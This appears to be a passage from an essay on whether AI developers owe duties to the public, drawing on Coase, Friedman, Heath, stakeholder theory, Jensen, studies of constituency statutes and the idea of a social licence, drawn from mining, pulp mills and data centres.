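Bargaining can't correct this, because too many people would have to take part. Coase points out that a bargain requires finding the other parties, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. When this costs more than the bargain would gain, whoever starts with the legal right keeps it. An AI company can't negotiate with everyone its model might affect, and neither side knows in advance who will be hurt, so whichever side the law first gives the right to will probably keep it. Coase considered government regulation more likely to help when a problem affects many people, as smoke does, though he generally thought that economists overestimated its benefits.

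He also warned against assuming that whoever causes the damage should always be the one to prevent it. In his example, smoke from a factory does $100 of damage a year. The factory could stop it for $90, but the residents could avoid it for $40. A $100 tax on the factory would lead it to choose the more expensive solution. Similarly, if a new AI model is good at breaking into computers, it may be cheaper for banks to repair their software than for the developer to hold the model back for a year, though that alone doesn't settle who should pay for the repairs.

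### Friedman and the unelected civil servant

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and the agent of nobody else. The owners generally want to make as much money as possible within the basic rules of society, which for Friedman include both law and "ethical custom". Some owners may instead set up a hospital or a school, whose manager's task is to provide certain services, but the manager is still the agent of the people who established it. Similarly, a company founded to benefit humanity can have a public purpose without having the public as its principal.

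Friedman's main objection to "social responsibility" is political. If an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires and more than is good for the company, the money comes from shareholders, customers or employees, who might have spent it differently. The executive is in effect taxing these people and deciding how to spend the proceeds. Those are functions of government, which democracies control through elections, legislatures and courts. Shareholders get to choose the executive only because the executive serves them. Someone who serves the public should be chosen as public officials are, "through a political process".

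This is a serious problem for the agency view. If the head of an AI company were the public's agent, it would be very odd for private investors to appoint that person, and Amodei's admission that no one elected him would be a reason to hold elections or to move the decisions to elected officials.

Friedman also doubted that executives would know what to do, since running a company doesn't make someone an expert in fighting inflation. This objection is weaker for AI safety, because developers probably understand their models better than most legislators do. It is still strong for questions such as how to divide the gains from AI between rich and poor countries.

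Friedman told people who thought social problems were too urgent to wait for politics that they had failed to persuade their fellow citizens and wanted to get their way undemocratically. His reply assumes that citizens know about the problem. Voters can't demand a law against a danger that appears only in a company's private test results. Friedman's rules of the game forbid deception and fraud, but a company can keep quiet about a danger without committing either.

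The pollution example also takes for granted who holds the right. An executive who reduces smoke beyond what the law requires is giving away the shareholders' money if the factory has a right to emit it, but is only ceasing to take something from the neighbours if they have a right to clean air. Friedman leaves this question to law and ethical custom, and doesn't say what should happen when they have not yet adapted to a new technology.

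### Heath's duties without a principal

The philosopher Joseph Heath offers a way to keep most of Friedman's structure while still expecting companies to do more than obey the law. In *The Uses and Abuses of Agency Theory* (2009), he gives a qualified defence of the theory. Some business ethicists had blamed its popularity in business schools for corporate scandals, because it seemed to teach future managers that everyone is selfish. Heath recommends it as a "critical-diagnostic tool" for showing where firms and markets are likely to break down if people have no moral constraints.

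Pouryousefi and Frooman, in *The Problem of Unilateralism in Agency Theory*, call this the cautionary-tale view. It treats selfishness as a supposition, used to find where things would go wrong if everyone took every chance to cheat. Those are the places where contracts can't prevent cheating and people have to be honest. For an AI company, they would include the choice of which test results to show an evaluator. An analyst can use the theory this way without deciding whether the public is the company's principal.

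Pouryousefi and Frooman also complain that agency theorists usually see risk as running only from agent to principal. In many relations, including the one between states and AI developers, each side depends on the other's hidden choices. A state can leak a developer's confidential data, or change the rules after the developer has built its data centres. If hidden information were enough to create an agency relation, the state would be the developer's agent as well. This is a good reason to use agency theory to find weak points in the relation, and a different theory to explain who serves whom.

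Heath's account of what companies owe outsiders appears in an earlier paper, *Business Ethics Without Stakeholders* (2006), and has become known as the market failures approach. On his account, society lets companies pursue profit because, under the right conditions, competition for profit leads them to make what people want at the lowest cost. Those conditions include well-informed customers, real competition and prices that reflect all the costs. When the conditions fail, a company can profit without doing anyone else any good, for instance by dumping its waste in a river or selling a product whose faults customers can't detect. The justification for pursuing profit doesn't cover these cases, and Heath argues that companies shouldn't seek such profit even when it is legal.

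On this approach, managers are still the shareholders' agents, and the public is not their principal. But there are limits on what managers may do for shareholders, much as a lawyer who works only for the client still may not lie to the court. Companies should reduce the costs they impose on others and the gaps in what their customers know, and they should not oppose regulation that corrects market failures. An AI company that followed this advice would publish bad test results that matter to its customers and would not lobby against a law that made it pay for damage to outsiders.

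Heath thereby fills the gap Friedman left between existing law and what a fair market would need. Friedman's objection about taxation is also much weaker here, because the company is only giving up gains it could make at someone else's expense, and the manager isn't choosing good causes to support with other people's money.

The approach has two weaknesses when applied to AI. One comes from the theory of the second best, which says that when several market conditions fail at once, repairing one doesn't necessarily improve the result. A careful developer might spend six months reducing a risk and lose its customers to a careless rival, which could leave the public facing more risk than before. Companies can easily abuse this argument, since each can claim to be the careful one, but it isn't always wrong. It suggests that restraint by a single company works best where it loses the company little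 business, and that other restraint requires rules that bind every company.

The other weakness is that Heath's duties cover only market failures. The translator who lost work to AI has no claim under them. People who worry that a few companies will gain too much political power have no claim either, unless the companies gain it by suppressing competition or through some other market failure.

### Trusts, partial agency and government

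Defenders of the agency view can return to the comparison with a trust, which is a good answer to the demand for a contract and for the public's consent. The comparison also matters for the baseline, because a trustee must advance the beneficiaries' interests, not merely avoid harming them. A company could therefore owe the public loyalty without being its agent.

A duty of loyalty to the public doesn't give the public control over a developer or the power to dismiss it. DeMott explains that an agent is an extension of the principal, while a trustee can be a substitute who decides what is best for someone else. The law recognises an "agent-trustee", a trustee whom the beneficiaries or the founder of the trust can control, but the public has no such control over any AI company. OpenAI's promise binds only OpenAI, so legislators who wanted every developer to owe the public loyalty would have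 to create a new fiduciary duty.

Another reply is that a relation can be partly agency, as the law accepts. A stockbroker is the client's agent when buying shares and becomes the client's creditor by lending money for the purchase. As a creditor, the broker can sell the shares against the client's wishes if the client fails to keep enough money in the account. So when a government department hires an AI company to act for it under its instructions, the company can be the department's agent for that job, because the department chose the company, both agreed, and the department can give orders and end the arrangement.

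This reply succeeds fully for the job itself but doesn't apply outside it. When the same company trains its next model, it is still acting on its own account. A defender also cannot combine incomplete elements, such as some consent and a little control, and call the result partial agency, because each part of a relation either meets the whole definition or is something other than agency.

Courts have sometimes imposed an agent's duties shortly before the agency relationship began. In *Martin v. Heinold Commodities* (1994), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a commodities broker had to explain its complicated fees to people who were not yet its clients, since they had no other way to find out. The public depends on AI companies for information in much the same way. But the court's reasoning relied on the customers being about to become the broker's principals, and the public is not about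 to enter such a relationship with AI companies.

The most promising reply is that the public acts through its government. A legislature could supply most of the missing elements. It could require a licence for training the most capable models, and so have a say in who trains them. It could attach instructions to the licence and revoke it if a company ignored them. If the law also reserved such training to the state and its licensees, the companies would be exercising a power that the state had delegated to them. Friedman would probably have disliked this arrangement, but it would answer his objection that public servants need a political appointment.

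Licensing alone would not create loyalty, though, any more than a driving licence does. The legislature would have to add a duty to serve the public, and the companies would have to accept it as a condition of doing business. Until then, the reply shows only that the public could become a principal.

Even this would make only the people whom the government represents principals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies, and about 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States. Someone in Kenya can suffer from a badly tested model as much as someone in Ohio, but can't vote for the Congress that could control its developer. Kenya's government can regulate what the company sells there, but has little influence over what it builds in California. Most of humanity is therefore likely to remain an outside party, however American law develops.

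## Stakeholder theory

Stakeholder theory, which the management scholar R. Edward Freeman set out in his 1984 book *Strategic Management*, would give everyone a company affects a claim on its managers' attention. A factory's neighbours, for example, would have that claim before the factory harmed them, whereas now they can only object once it does. Freeman's definition of a stakeholder also covers everyone a badly tested AI model might harm, including people in other countries who have never used it.

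*Stakeholder Theory* (Parmar, Freeman and colleagues, 2010) traces the word "stakeholder" to a 1963 memo at the Stanford Research Institute, whose staff used it to challenge the idea that managers need to respond only to stockholders. Freeman saw a business as a set of relationships among customers, suppliers, employees, financiers, communities and managers, and the executive's job as creating as much value as possible for these groups and managing how they share it. When their interests conflict, the executive should look for a plan that serves more of them before accepting a trade-off. For example, if an AI developer's customers want a new model now and its testers want three more months, the developer might first release the model to a few customers it monitors closely.

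Freeman's book was mainly advice on strategy, though, and in practice it was less inclusive than the definition. Goodpaster (1991), in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis*, quotes a passage in which Freeman accepts that managers "must be willing to ignore certain groups" that currently have little or no impact on the company. Most people who don't use AI products are in that position. Freeman and two co-authors later proposed a narrower definition that covers only the groups a firm needs in order to exist.

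### Descriptive, instrumental and normative versions

In 1995 Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston separated three kinds of claim that other writers had mixed up. Descriptive stakeholder theory is about what managers do. Instrumental theory is about results, such as whether companies that treat stakeholders well make more money. Normative theory is about what managers should do, and Donaldson and Preston considered it the core of stakeholder theory.

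The claim that AI developers owe something to the public depends on the normative version of stakeholder theory. If a researcher found that executives at Google and OpenAI do think about the public when they plan a release, that wouldn't show they were obligated to.

The instrumental version comes closer because it at least gives companies a reason to act, but the evidence for it is mixed. Parmar and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Choi and Wang, who found that good stakeholder relations helped successful companies stay ahead for longer and struggling ones recover faster. But Margolis and Walsh, who reviewed 95 studies of companies' social and financial performance, concluded that the positive link reported in more than half of them was questionable because the studies differed so much in their samples and measures. Even a reliable link would do little for people outside the market, because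 it would give companies a reason to protect a group only to the extent that doing so is profitable. Where it is profitable, a manager who cared only about shareholders would do the same.

A normative version of stakeholder theory has to explain why managers owe people anything. Of the explanations that Parmar and colleagues list, two matter most here. The first is that fairness requires whoever accepts the benefits of a cooperative scheme to give something back to those who contribute to it. This covers an AI company's engineers and customers, and arguably the people who wrote the text its models learned from, but not a farmer who contributed nothing. The second is Kantian and covers the farmer too, because it forbids treating anyone merely as a means to someone else's ends.

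However, a company can respect the farmer in this sense and still be run for other people's benefit. Some stakeholder theorists accept this and distinguish primary stakeholders, who have close and formal ties to the firm and may be owed special duties like those owed to shareholders, from secondary stakeholders, who are owed only ordinary moral duties such as not being harmed. If non-users are secondary stakeholders, they have roughly the same claims as the factory's neighbours, and the theory gives them little more than a better chance of being considered in advance.

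Freeman rejects Donaldson and Preston's division because he thinks it encourages people to believe that a business decision can have no moral content. That is a fair warning about AI, where the commercial choice of a release date also determines how much risk other people will bear. But the division is useful for asking whether a company would keep protecting the public once doing so stopped being profitable.

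### Managers as agents of every group

Hill and Jones (1992), in *Stakeholder-Agency Theory*, keep the agency model but change who the principals are. Like Jensen and Meckling, they treat the firm as a meeting point of contracts, but they count both written and implicit contracts. Each stakeholder group supplies something the firm needs and expects something in return. Employees supply skill and time and expect decent pay and conditions, while customers supply revenue and expect value for money. Managers are the only group that deals with all the others, and they control the firm's decisions. Hill and Jones therefore treat them as agents of all the other groups, not just of the shareholders.

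An implicit contract rests on expectations the firm has created through vague promises or past dealings. An engineer who turned down better pay elsewhere because of an AI company's public promises has such a contract, and so has a reasonable complaint if the company breaks those promises.

Each group then faces the same problems of hidden action and hidden information. Hill and Jones use this to explain why institutions such as unions and consumer groups exist. A single customer can't afford to investigate a company, but thousands can share the cost. Hill and Jones also drop the assumption that markets quickly correct any unfairness. A business that has rebuilt its software around one developer's model can't easily switch when the developer raises prices, so the developer may be able to keep it on poor terms for years.

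It is much less clear that people who never use a developer's products have an implicit contract with it. Hill and Jones include the general public because, they argue, taxpayers provide a firm with national infrastructure and expect it in return to obey the rules and not make their lives worse. AI developers rely on public roads, courts and universities, but other businesses do too, and what taxpayers get in return is again what a neighbour can expect. The argument also does not cover someone in Kenya, who has not paid for the infrastructure in California.

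A developer's public promises, such as OpenAI's commitment to humanity, might create a contract with non-users, as in the engineer's case. But the engineer relied on the promise and gave something up for it, and most of humanity has done neither. A model can also affect people through somebody else's use of it, such as a loan applicant whose bank uses it to screen applications. The applicant deals with the bank, and the bank has a contract with the developer, but the applicant has no direct connection to the developer.

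The theory therefore works well for the groups that trade with an AI company and badly for everyone else. Even where it works, being a principal may not help a group much. Suppose the factory's neighbours became the manager's principals alongside the owner but could not pay a bonus or dismiss anyone. The manager would still work for the owner's bonus, so the neighbours would still breathe the fumes.

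### Power, legitimacy and urgency

In 1997 Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that when managers have many principals, which ones they listen to depends on three attributes. A group has power if it can make the company do something it otherwise wouldn't. It has legitimacy if people generally regard its claim as proper. Its claim is urgent if it is important to the group and can't wait. In this theory, managers give the most attention to groups they believe have all three.

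| Group | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | High, because rivals want to hire them | High, through employment contracts | High when a decision affects their work or conscience |
| Cloud partners | High, because they supply computing power and often capital | High, through commercial contracts | High when delays leave data centres idle |
| Users | Low for individuals, higher for large business customers | High, through the terms of service | High when a model fails or disappears |
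| Non-users | Low, except through governments, courts and the press | Moral and not contractual, so managers may dispute it | Potentially very high, but often unnoticed until harm occurs |

Employees showed their power at OpenAI in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Cloud partners may have even more influence, since they supply the chips a developer needs to train a large model, and several also own shares in the developers. Some legal scholars call groups with this much leverage over AI startups "superstakeholders". These groups won't necessarily use their leverage to protect the public. An engineer, for example, may care a great deal about safety and also hold stock that will be worth more if the next model comes out on time.

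Non-users have the weakest position. In Mitchell, Agle and Wood's terms, they are at best "dependent" stakeholders, with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power of their own. Their example is the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, where local residents had to rely on the state government and the courts to press their claims against Exxon. Claims are harder to press with AI because people may not know that a model contributed to a fraud or cyberattack that hurt them, whereas an oil slick is visible.

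The test predicts that managers will neglect non-users. It does not establish what people deserve, but it gives a reason to doubt that a normative duty to non-users would have much effect by itself.

### Goodpaster's paradox

Goodpaster separated stakeholder analysis, which means finding out whom a decision affects and how, from stakeholder synthesis, which means deciding what to do about it. An AI company could thoroughly analyze the risks to the public and then use the results only to prepare for lawsuits.

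Goodpaster described two natural ways of making the decision. Strategic managers consider other groups only because those groups can help or hurt the shareholders, which he called "business without ethics". Multi-fiduciary managers owe every group the same kind of loyalty they owe shareholders, which he called "ethics without business". The result is a paradox. Going beyond strategy seems essential, because people matter even when they can't affect profits. But it also seems illegitimate, because shareholders invested on the understanding that managers would be loyal to them in particular. If Alphabet's managers are as loyal to its competitors' customers and everyone else on Earth as they are to a pension fund that owns Alphabet shares, it is hard to see what special duty they still owe the fund.

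Defenders of wider duties have questioned whether the shareholders' position is so special. Directors owe shareholders loyalty largely because lawmakers thought this would make companies more productive, and lawmakers could change the rule if another served the public better. Parmar and colleagues add that shareholders can sell their stock at any time, while employees find it harder to change jobs and a town can't quickly replace a large employer. If fiduciary duties exist to protect people who depend on someone else's decisions, shareholders may need them less than others do.

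Conflicting loyalties are also less strange than the paradox suggests. A trustee may have to look after a widow who receives the income from a fund and children who will inherit the capital, and the law requires the trustee to be impartial between them. But the trust's founder has decided who the beneficiaries are and what each will receive, whereas nobody has settled how much profit an AI company's shareholders should give up to reduce a risk to strangers.

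Goodpaster's own, more modest solution was that shareholders can't authorise managers to do what the shareholders would have no right to do themselves. If it would be wrong for an investor to expose a town to serious danger for money, it is wrong for a manager to do so on the investor's behalf. Managers keep their special duty to shareholders, but they also have ordinary moral duties to everyone else. Heath reached a similar position by arguing from market failures, and thought that business ethics didn't need the concept of stakeholders. Neither view makes the public a principal with a claim to have the company run for the public's benefit.

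### Jensen's single objective

Michael Jensen, who co-wrote the 1976 agency paper, criticised stakeholder theory on different grounds in 2001. He argued that nobody can maximise several things at once unless they all rise and fall together. In his view, a manager with many objectives and no rule for trading them off effectively has no objective, and nobody can tell whether that manager has done well.

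Suppose an AI company has to choose between releasing a model now and testing it for six more months. All figures are expected values in billions of dollars.

| | Shareholders | Users | Non-users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +4 | +3 | −6 | +1 |
| Test for six months | +2 | +2 | −1 | +3 |

With equal weights, the company should wait. But the directors may regard the harm to non-users as speculative and give it half weight. Releasing now then scores 4 and waiting scores 3.5, so they can release the model and still report that they considered everyone. Without an agreed set of weights, the directors can defend either decision. Latsonas found the same weakness in OpenAI's duty to humanity.

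Jensen wanted managers to maximise the long-run value of the firm. He thought they should treat employees, customers and communities well, because a firm that mistreats them can't prosper for long, but when these groups' interests conflict, managers should choose the option that adds most to the firm's long-run value. In the example, this rule clearly requires the company to release the model now, which leaves the public with an extra 5 billion of harm. Jensen accepted that maximising a firm's value doesn't maximise social welfare when there are externalities or monopolies, and he left it to governments to correct them. His argument is therefore strongest for companies whose decisions mainly affect people they trade with, and weaker for frontier developers, because much of the effect of their decisions falls on other people.

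His single objective is also less precise than it looks. Directors can defend almost any decision as good for long-run value, including an expensive safety programme that might prevent a ruinous accident in 2035. Parmar and colleagues also object that financial economists treat dealings with stakeholders as a zero-sum game, in which one group's gain must be another's loss. Fair treatment may increase the total over a longer period. This is true of some choices, but a company that has to decide within a day whether to release a model often can't avoid a trade-off.

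A better answer to Jensen is to turn some objectives into limits. A company could be required to pass a specified safety test before release and be free to pursue profit after that. Outsiders could check whether it had passed. But someone has to set the test and decide how hard it should be, and if the directors do this, Jensen's objection applies again.

### What directors did with their discretion

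Directors of many American companies have long had the freedom that stakeholder theorists recommend. More than thirty states have passed constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider employees, customers and other groups when they sell the company. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021) examined how directors used this freedom. They studied 110 sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, each worth at least $50 million, in 17 states with such statutes. They chose private equity because these buyers usually borrow heavily and have strong reasons to cut costs. An earlier study had found that employment fell by 13% in the two years after such buyouts, relative to comparable firms.

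The directors could bargain. Talks lasted 195 days on average, and the terms improved during them in 78% of the deals. Bebchuk and colleagues read the agreements to see who had benefited.

- Shareholders received an average of 30% more than the earlier share price.
- Executives as a group received an average of $24.5 million per deal in compensation-related payments (the median was $8 million), on top of the gains on their own shares.
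- In 97% of the deals, nothing limited the buyer's freedom to fire employees. In 68%, the buyer promised to maintain the pay of those it kept, typically for a year.
- One agreement protected customers, by keeping an existing privacy policy. None protected suppliers, creditors or the environment.
- Buyers made vague pledges to keep the headquarters where it was in 8% of the deals and to continue local investment or charity in 4%.
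- In 94% of the agreements, a clause prevented employees and other third parties from enforcing any promise made for their benefit.

The sale of the food company Heinz was one of the few with pledges to the local community. Two months after the sale closed, Heinz announced 600 job cuts in the United States and Canada, 350 of them in its home city of Pittsburgh. No sale agreement contained any protection for society at large, although statutes covering about half of the deals explicitly allowed directors to consider it.

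Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that directors had no incentive to ask for stakeholder protections, having tested two other explanations. The first is that directors thought the statutes let them help stakeholders only when this also helped shareholders. However, the results were much the same in 37 deals under statutes that explicitly reject giving shareholders priority. The second is that directors feared shareholders would vote down a deal with a lower price. In 30 deals, the premium was above 25% and holders of more than 70% of all shares voted in favour, so directors had room to trade some of the premium for protections, yet the overwhelming majority of these deals had none.

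The sample is biased because it includes only companies that were sold, which leaves out any directors who refused an offer because it would have eliminated too many jobs. Directors who are about to leave after a sale also have little reason to worry about the company's future relations with its staff, unlike directors of a continuing business. The study may therefore underestimate how well companies treat employees and customers from day to day. This matters less for non-users, because a developer doesn't depend on their goodwill in the same way, even when it plans to stay in business. Non-users have to rely on directors who will protect them even when doing so is unprofitable, and the study found very few such directors.

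Public commitments don't seem to help much. JD Supra describes a case study of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk in which Bebchuk, Kastiel and Anna Toniolo argue that the company's leaders disregarded stakeholders after years of proclaiming commitments to them. The three don't accuse the leaders of breaking their legal duties.

### Board seats, wider duties, consultation and reporting

Stakeholder theorists would respond to such findings by changing who takes part in a company's decisions, and some favour board seats for groups other than shareholders. In Germany, employees of companies with more than 2,000 workers elect half of the supervisory board, although the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. A public representative on an AI company's board could read the test results that the company redacts for everyone else, but would normally have to keep them confidential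 and could be outvoted. It also isn't obvious who should choose a representative for all the people who don't use the company's products.

Legislators could also require directors to consider the public, which constituency statutes only permit them to do. Public benefit corporation law already partly does this. The wording of the duty would matter less than who could enforce it. If only shareholders can sue, enforcement depends on investors who may have profited from the breach.

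Consultation and reporting are easier to adopt. A developer could ask outside groups about a model's risks before release, then publish what it heard and how it responded. This would help most with dangers the company had overlooked, such as a hospital's dependence on old software that a new model could break into. In Goodpaster's terms, however, it improves the analysis without changing the synthesis, the stage where the company decides what to do, so the company could still release the model after listening carefully to the hospital.

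Under all of these remedies, the directors still decide how much the public's interests count, and in most companies the shareholders elect all or most of the directors. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) fear that relying on directors to protect stakeholders obscures the need for laws and regulations that would protect them.

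## Social license

The directors in the study by Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita could neglect employees and towns without suffering for it. A social license is the continuing acceptance of a company by the people it affects, and it matters where the company would suffer for such neglect. No office issues the license, and a company may learn that it has lost it only when people block a road, boycott a product or vote for a politician who promises to close the site.

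### Origins in mining

In 1996 a waste dam failed at a Philippine mine run by the Canadian company Placer Dome. Toxic mud poured into a river and buried a village. An American opinion poll that year ranked mining last among 24 industries, behind tobacco. According to the usual account, the Placer Dome executive James Cooney told World Bank officials in 1997 that the industry needed a "social license to operate", and the phrase spread from there.

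*Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’* (Vanclay, 2026) shows that Cooney did not coin the phrase. Several people, including a Shell executive and the head of an Australian bank, had used it in 1996 as if everyone knew what it meant. A British inquiry into the future of business had already used "licence to operate" in the same sense. Its director recalls hearing the idea in 1992 from a former BP executive, who described it as common in the extractive industries. So the idea probably came from mining and oil, but some years earlier than most people think.

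One of Vanclay's examples shows how much a social license can differ from a legal permit. In December 1996, the deputy chairman of the mining company BHP said that a company needs broad community consent. He admitted that BHP had not listened carefully enough to people along the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea, where its mine had caused heavy sedimentation. The landholders had gone to court and won a settlement. BHP still obtained a permit for a diamond mine in Canada, after a two-year public review in which people from the Ok Tedi region spoke against it.

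In 2011 Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, who advised mining companies, described the social license as a scale with four levels:

- Withheld or withdrawn: local people reject the project and may try to stop it.
- Acceptance: they tolerate the project because they consider it legitimate, meaning that the company has dealt with them according to rules they recognise.
- Approval: they support it because the company is also credible. It has negotiated formal commitments with them, and they believe it will keep these.
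- Psychological identification: they trust the company enough to regard the project as partly their own.

The difference between acceptance and approval matters in practice. Wind farm researchers found that residents answer differently when asked whether they would accept a project than when asked whether they would support it. People often accept something because they don't think they can change it.

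### Why a company would do more than the law requires

Suppose the factory from the earlier examples wants to expand, and its neighbours can hold up the planning permit. A delay would cost the owner 40, and the chance of one is 25% without a chimney filter and 5% with it. The filter therefore reduces the expected cost of delay from 10 to 2, so the owner will pay up to 8 for it even though no law requires it. In general, a company will spend no more on pleasing people than the loss they could cause it, multiplied by how much the spending reduces the chance of that loss.

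This calculation leaves out the damage from the fumes. If the neighbours suffer 64 worth of harm but can't tell where it comes from, they won't object and the owner won't buy the filter. Yet the owner may spend a lot to remove fumes that are harmless but ugly. A social license protects people in proportion to the trouble they can cause a company, which may have little to do with how badly the company hurts them.

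In the earlier bargaining example, the neighbours did best when they had a legal right to forbid the fumes. A social license can give people something close to that right without a court, but only if they organise. Organising is hard because each neighbour benefits from the cleaner air whether or not they helped.

### The study of pulp mills

In *Social License and Environment Protection* (working paper 2002, journal article 2004), Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton tested whether such pressure changes what companies do. They chose pulp mills because change is difficult in that industry. Mills pollute water and smell bad, but customers buy pulp largely on price, so managers have to fight for any spending the law doesn't require.

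The three researchers picked 15 mills that made bleached pulp with the same technology, in Washington State, Georgia, British Columbia, Australia and New Zealand. One closed during the study. They did not choose the mills at random, because they wanted some with an excellent environmental reputation and some without. They held about 70 interviews, mainly with managers but also with regulators and activists, and collected pollution figures for most of the mills.

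Nine American and Canadian mills discharged, on average, less than 40% of what their permits allowed for two common water pollutants, partly to avoid breaking the law by accident. Mills also took or considered measures that no law required. One spent $13 million on odour controls, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. Another considered condensers to remove its steam, which was 99.5% water, because thousands of motorists could see it from a highway.

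A more telling comparison is between two mills in the same American state, under the same laws. The cleaner one stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices and close to several environmental groups. The dirtier one was the main employer in a small town miles from the nearest large city. Its owner had more money, but its managers felt much less pressure from local people.

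Gunningham and colleagues could not measure how strong the social pressure on each mill was, so they relied heavily on what managers told them, and managers tend to describe themselves as good neighbours. They interviewed activists for only 6 of the 14 mills. The two mills in the same state may also have differed in ways unrelated to their neighbours. The study makes it plausible that social pressure changed the mills' behaviour, but it can't show by how much.

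Public pressure on pulp mills depended heavily on the law. New Zealand had given residents the right to challenge a mill's permit, and one mill faced 169 written submissions and 32 speakers at a hearing. British Columbia published a list of polluters, which managers feared because the public was less forgiving than the regulators. The largest improvement also involved legislation. After chemists found dioxin, a very toxic compound, in shellfish near British Columbia's mills, Greenpeace organised protests and a boycott in Germany. In 1991 the province ordered mills to eliminate discharges of chlorinated compounds by the end of 2002. By 1998 the highest discharge had fallen from 6 kilograms per ton of pulp to about 0.7. Discharges fell much less in the United States, which had no such rule and exported less pulp to Europe.

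Profits limited what the mills would do. The paper company Champion spent $330 million on a mill in North Carolina and reduced its chlorinated discharges far below what regulators later required. Pulp prices fell, the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999. A Canadian company that invested early in chlorine-free pulp lost money and replaced its managing director, and few others wanted to follow.

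### Criticism of the idea

Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, argue that the social license emerged as the mining industry's response to opposition and a way to stay viable. In their view, it drew attention to social problems but gave companies no plan for working with communities on development. They want companies to stop treating communities mainly as a source of risk. The pulp mill interviews partly support this criticism. One senior official described his company's environmental stewardship as risk management, and some mills tried to buy off complaints with better drinking water or win people over with publicity campaigns in local schools.

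Lawyers in Canada have worried, conversely, that the idea gives opponents too much power. According to *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2019), the term has no agreed meaning and threatens the rule of law, because a project can pass every official review and still face the objection that it has no social license. Nobody can say who has to agree to a project or how many people must do so.

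Vanclay defends social license as a metaphor that nobody should try to measure. Communities grant the license, so a company can't just announce that it has one, and a lack of protest doesn't prove that people agree. He believes that using the idea this way gives communities more power and gives a company's staff a reason to consider them. This is a good answer to a company that uses the term in its advertising, but it doesn't help much with the Canadian complaint, because a license that nobody can measure can't settle a dispute over whether a company has it. Vanclay's version also presupposes a community that can grant or refuse the license, and an AI model, unlike most mines, doesn't have one.

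### Data centres and their neighbours

Data centres are the part of the AI industry that most resembles mining, because they use land, water and a lot of electricity, and people live next to them. Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes report in *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence* (World Economic Forum, 2026) that American opponents blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion in projects in 2025. The figure matches a count by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, that covered only the second quarter of that year. That count includes the full value of every blocked or delayed project, although a company that opens a $5 billion data centre a year late loses much less than $5 billion. Still, neighbours can clearly impose costs that companies notice.

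The benefits they have obtained in return relate to data centres. Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes mention a Microsoft pledge to nearby communities, a pledge by several technology companies to protect electricity customers, and schemes in Finland and Sweden that warm homes with waste heat. None of these affects what a model can do or how long its developer tests it.

This is what the theory would predict. A planning board can usually rule on noise and water, but not on safety tests. A town might ask for such tests in a community benefit agreement, a contract in which a company makes enforceable promises in return for local support. But almost all the benefits of safer models would go to people elsewhere, so residents have little reason to use their bargaining power on the tests when they could ask for lower electricity bills. If they refuse the data centre, the company may build it in another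 state and train the same model there.

Opposition could still affect models indirectly. If enough places refused data centres, computing power would become scarcer and developers would train large models more slowly. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, notes that some American lawmakers have proposed a federal moratorium on certain new data centres until the government can assess their effects on communities and the environment. But a shortage of computing power would slow careful and careless developers alike. It would give people more time to prepare for new models but would not reward a company for testing its models more thoroughly.

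Neighbours also often have less power than the blocked projects suggest. IHRB finds that communities often report being consulted but not feeling heard, because companies collect information from them and then make the decisions themselves. In Europe, technology companies successfully lobbied for legal provisions that prevent residents and journalists from learning how much energy and water individual data centres use, which is the kind of information the pulp mills' neighbours relied on.

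### Who could refuse a model

Many Americans seem to accept AI companies grudgingly at best. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, reported by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Public disapproval does not harm a company until somebody acts on it. A person can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and use a chatbot the same evening. Conversely, national polls show large majorities in favour of wind power, yet local opponents often stop particular wind farms. In both cases the national poll is a poor guide to what companies will face, because opposition depends on a fairly small number of people with a strong local reason to go to hearings and file objections, and nobody has such a reason to oppose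 a frontier model.

A technology can lose its social license even if it has no local community around it. IHRB's *Government Approval Not Enough, Businesses Need Social License* cites genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in Germany. Gunningham and colleagues recount that European shoppers turned against modified food so strongly that the seed company Monsanto had to restructure. So a scattered public can reject a technology if people can choose not to buy it or can persuade a government to ban it.

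Boycotts and bans are both harder with AI. A customer can switch from one chatbot to another but may not know which model their bank uses to check loan applications. Businesses buy many of these models, and they may care more about price and quality than about a boycott. A ban also may not protect the people who impose it. When Europeans refused genetically modified crops, American farmers kept growing them, with little effect on what Europeans ate. If Europeans refused an AI model, a criminal in another country could still use it to break into a European hospital's computers. A government could also require companies to get its permission before releasing a model, but that would be a legal license, which the public would control only through the government.

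### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics tried to penalize the company for its conduct by attacking its reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

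The signatories are an unusual coalition. They include Nate Soares, who heads an institute that warns of extinction from AI; Guillaume Verdon, who became known under the name Beff Jezos for wanting AI to develop faster; and Oliver Hart, who shared the Nobel Prize with Holmström for work on contracts. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort, and *AISN #86*, the center's own newsletter, reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

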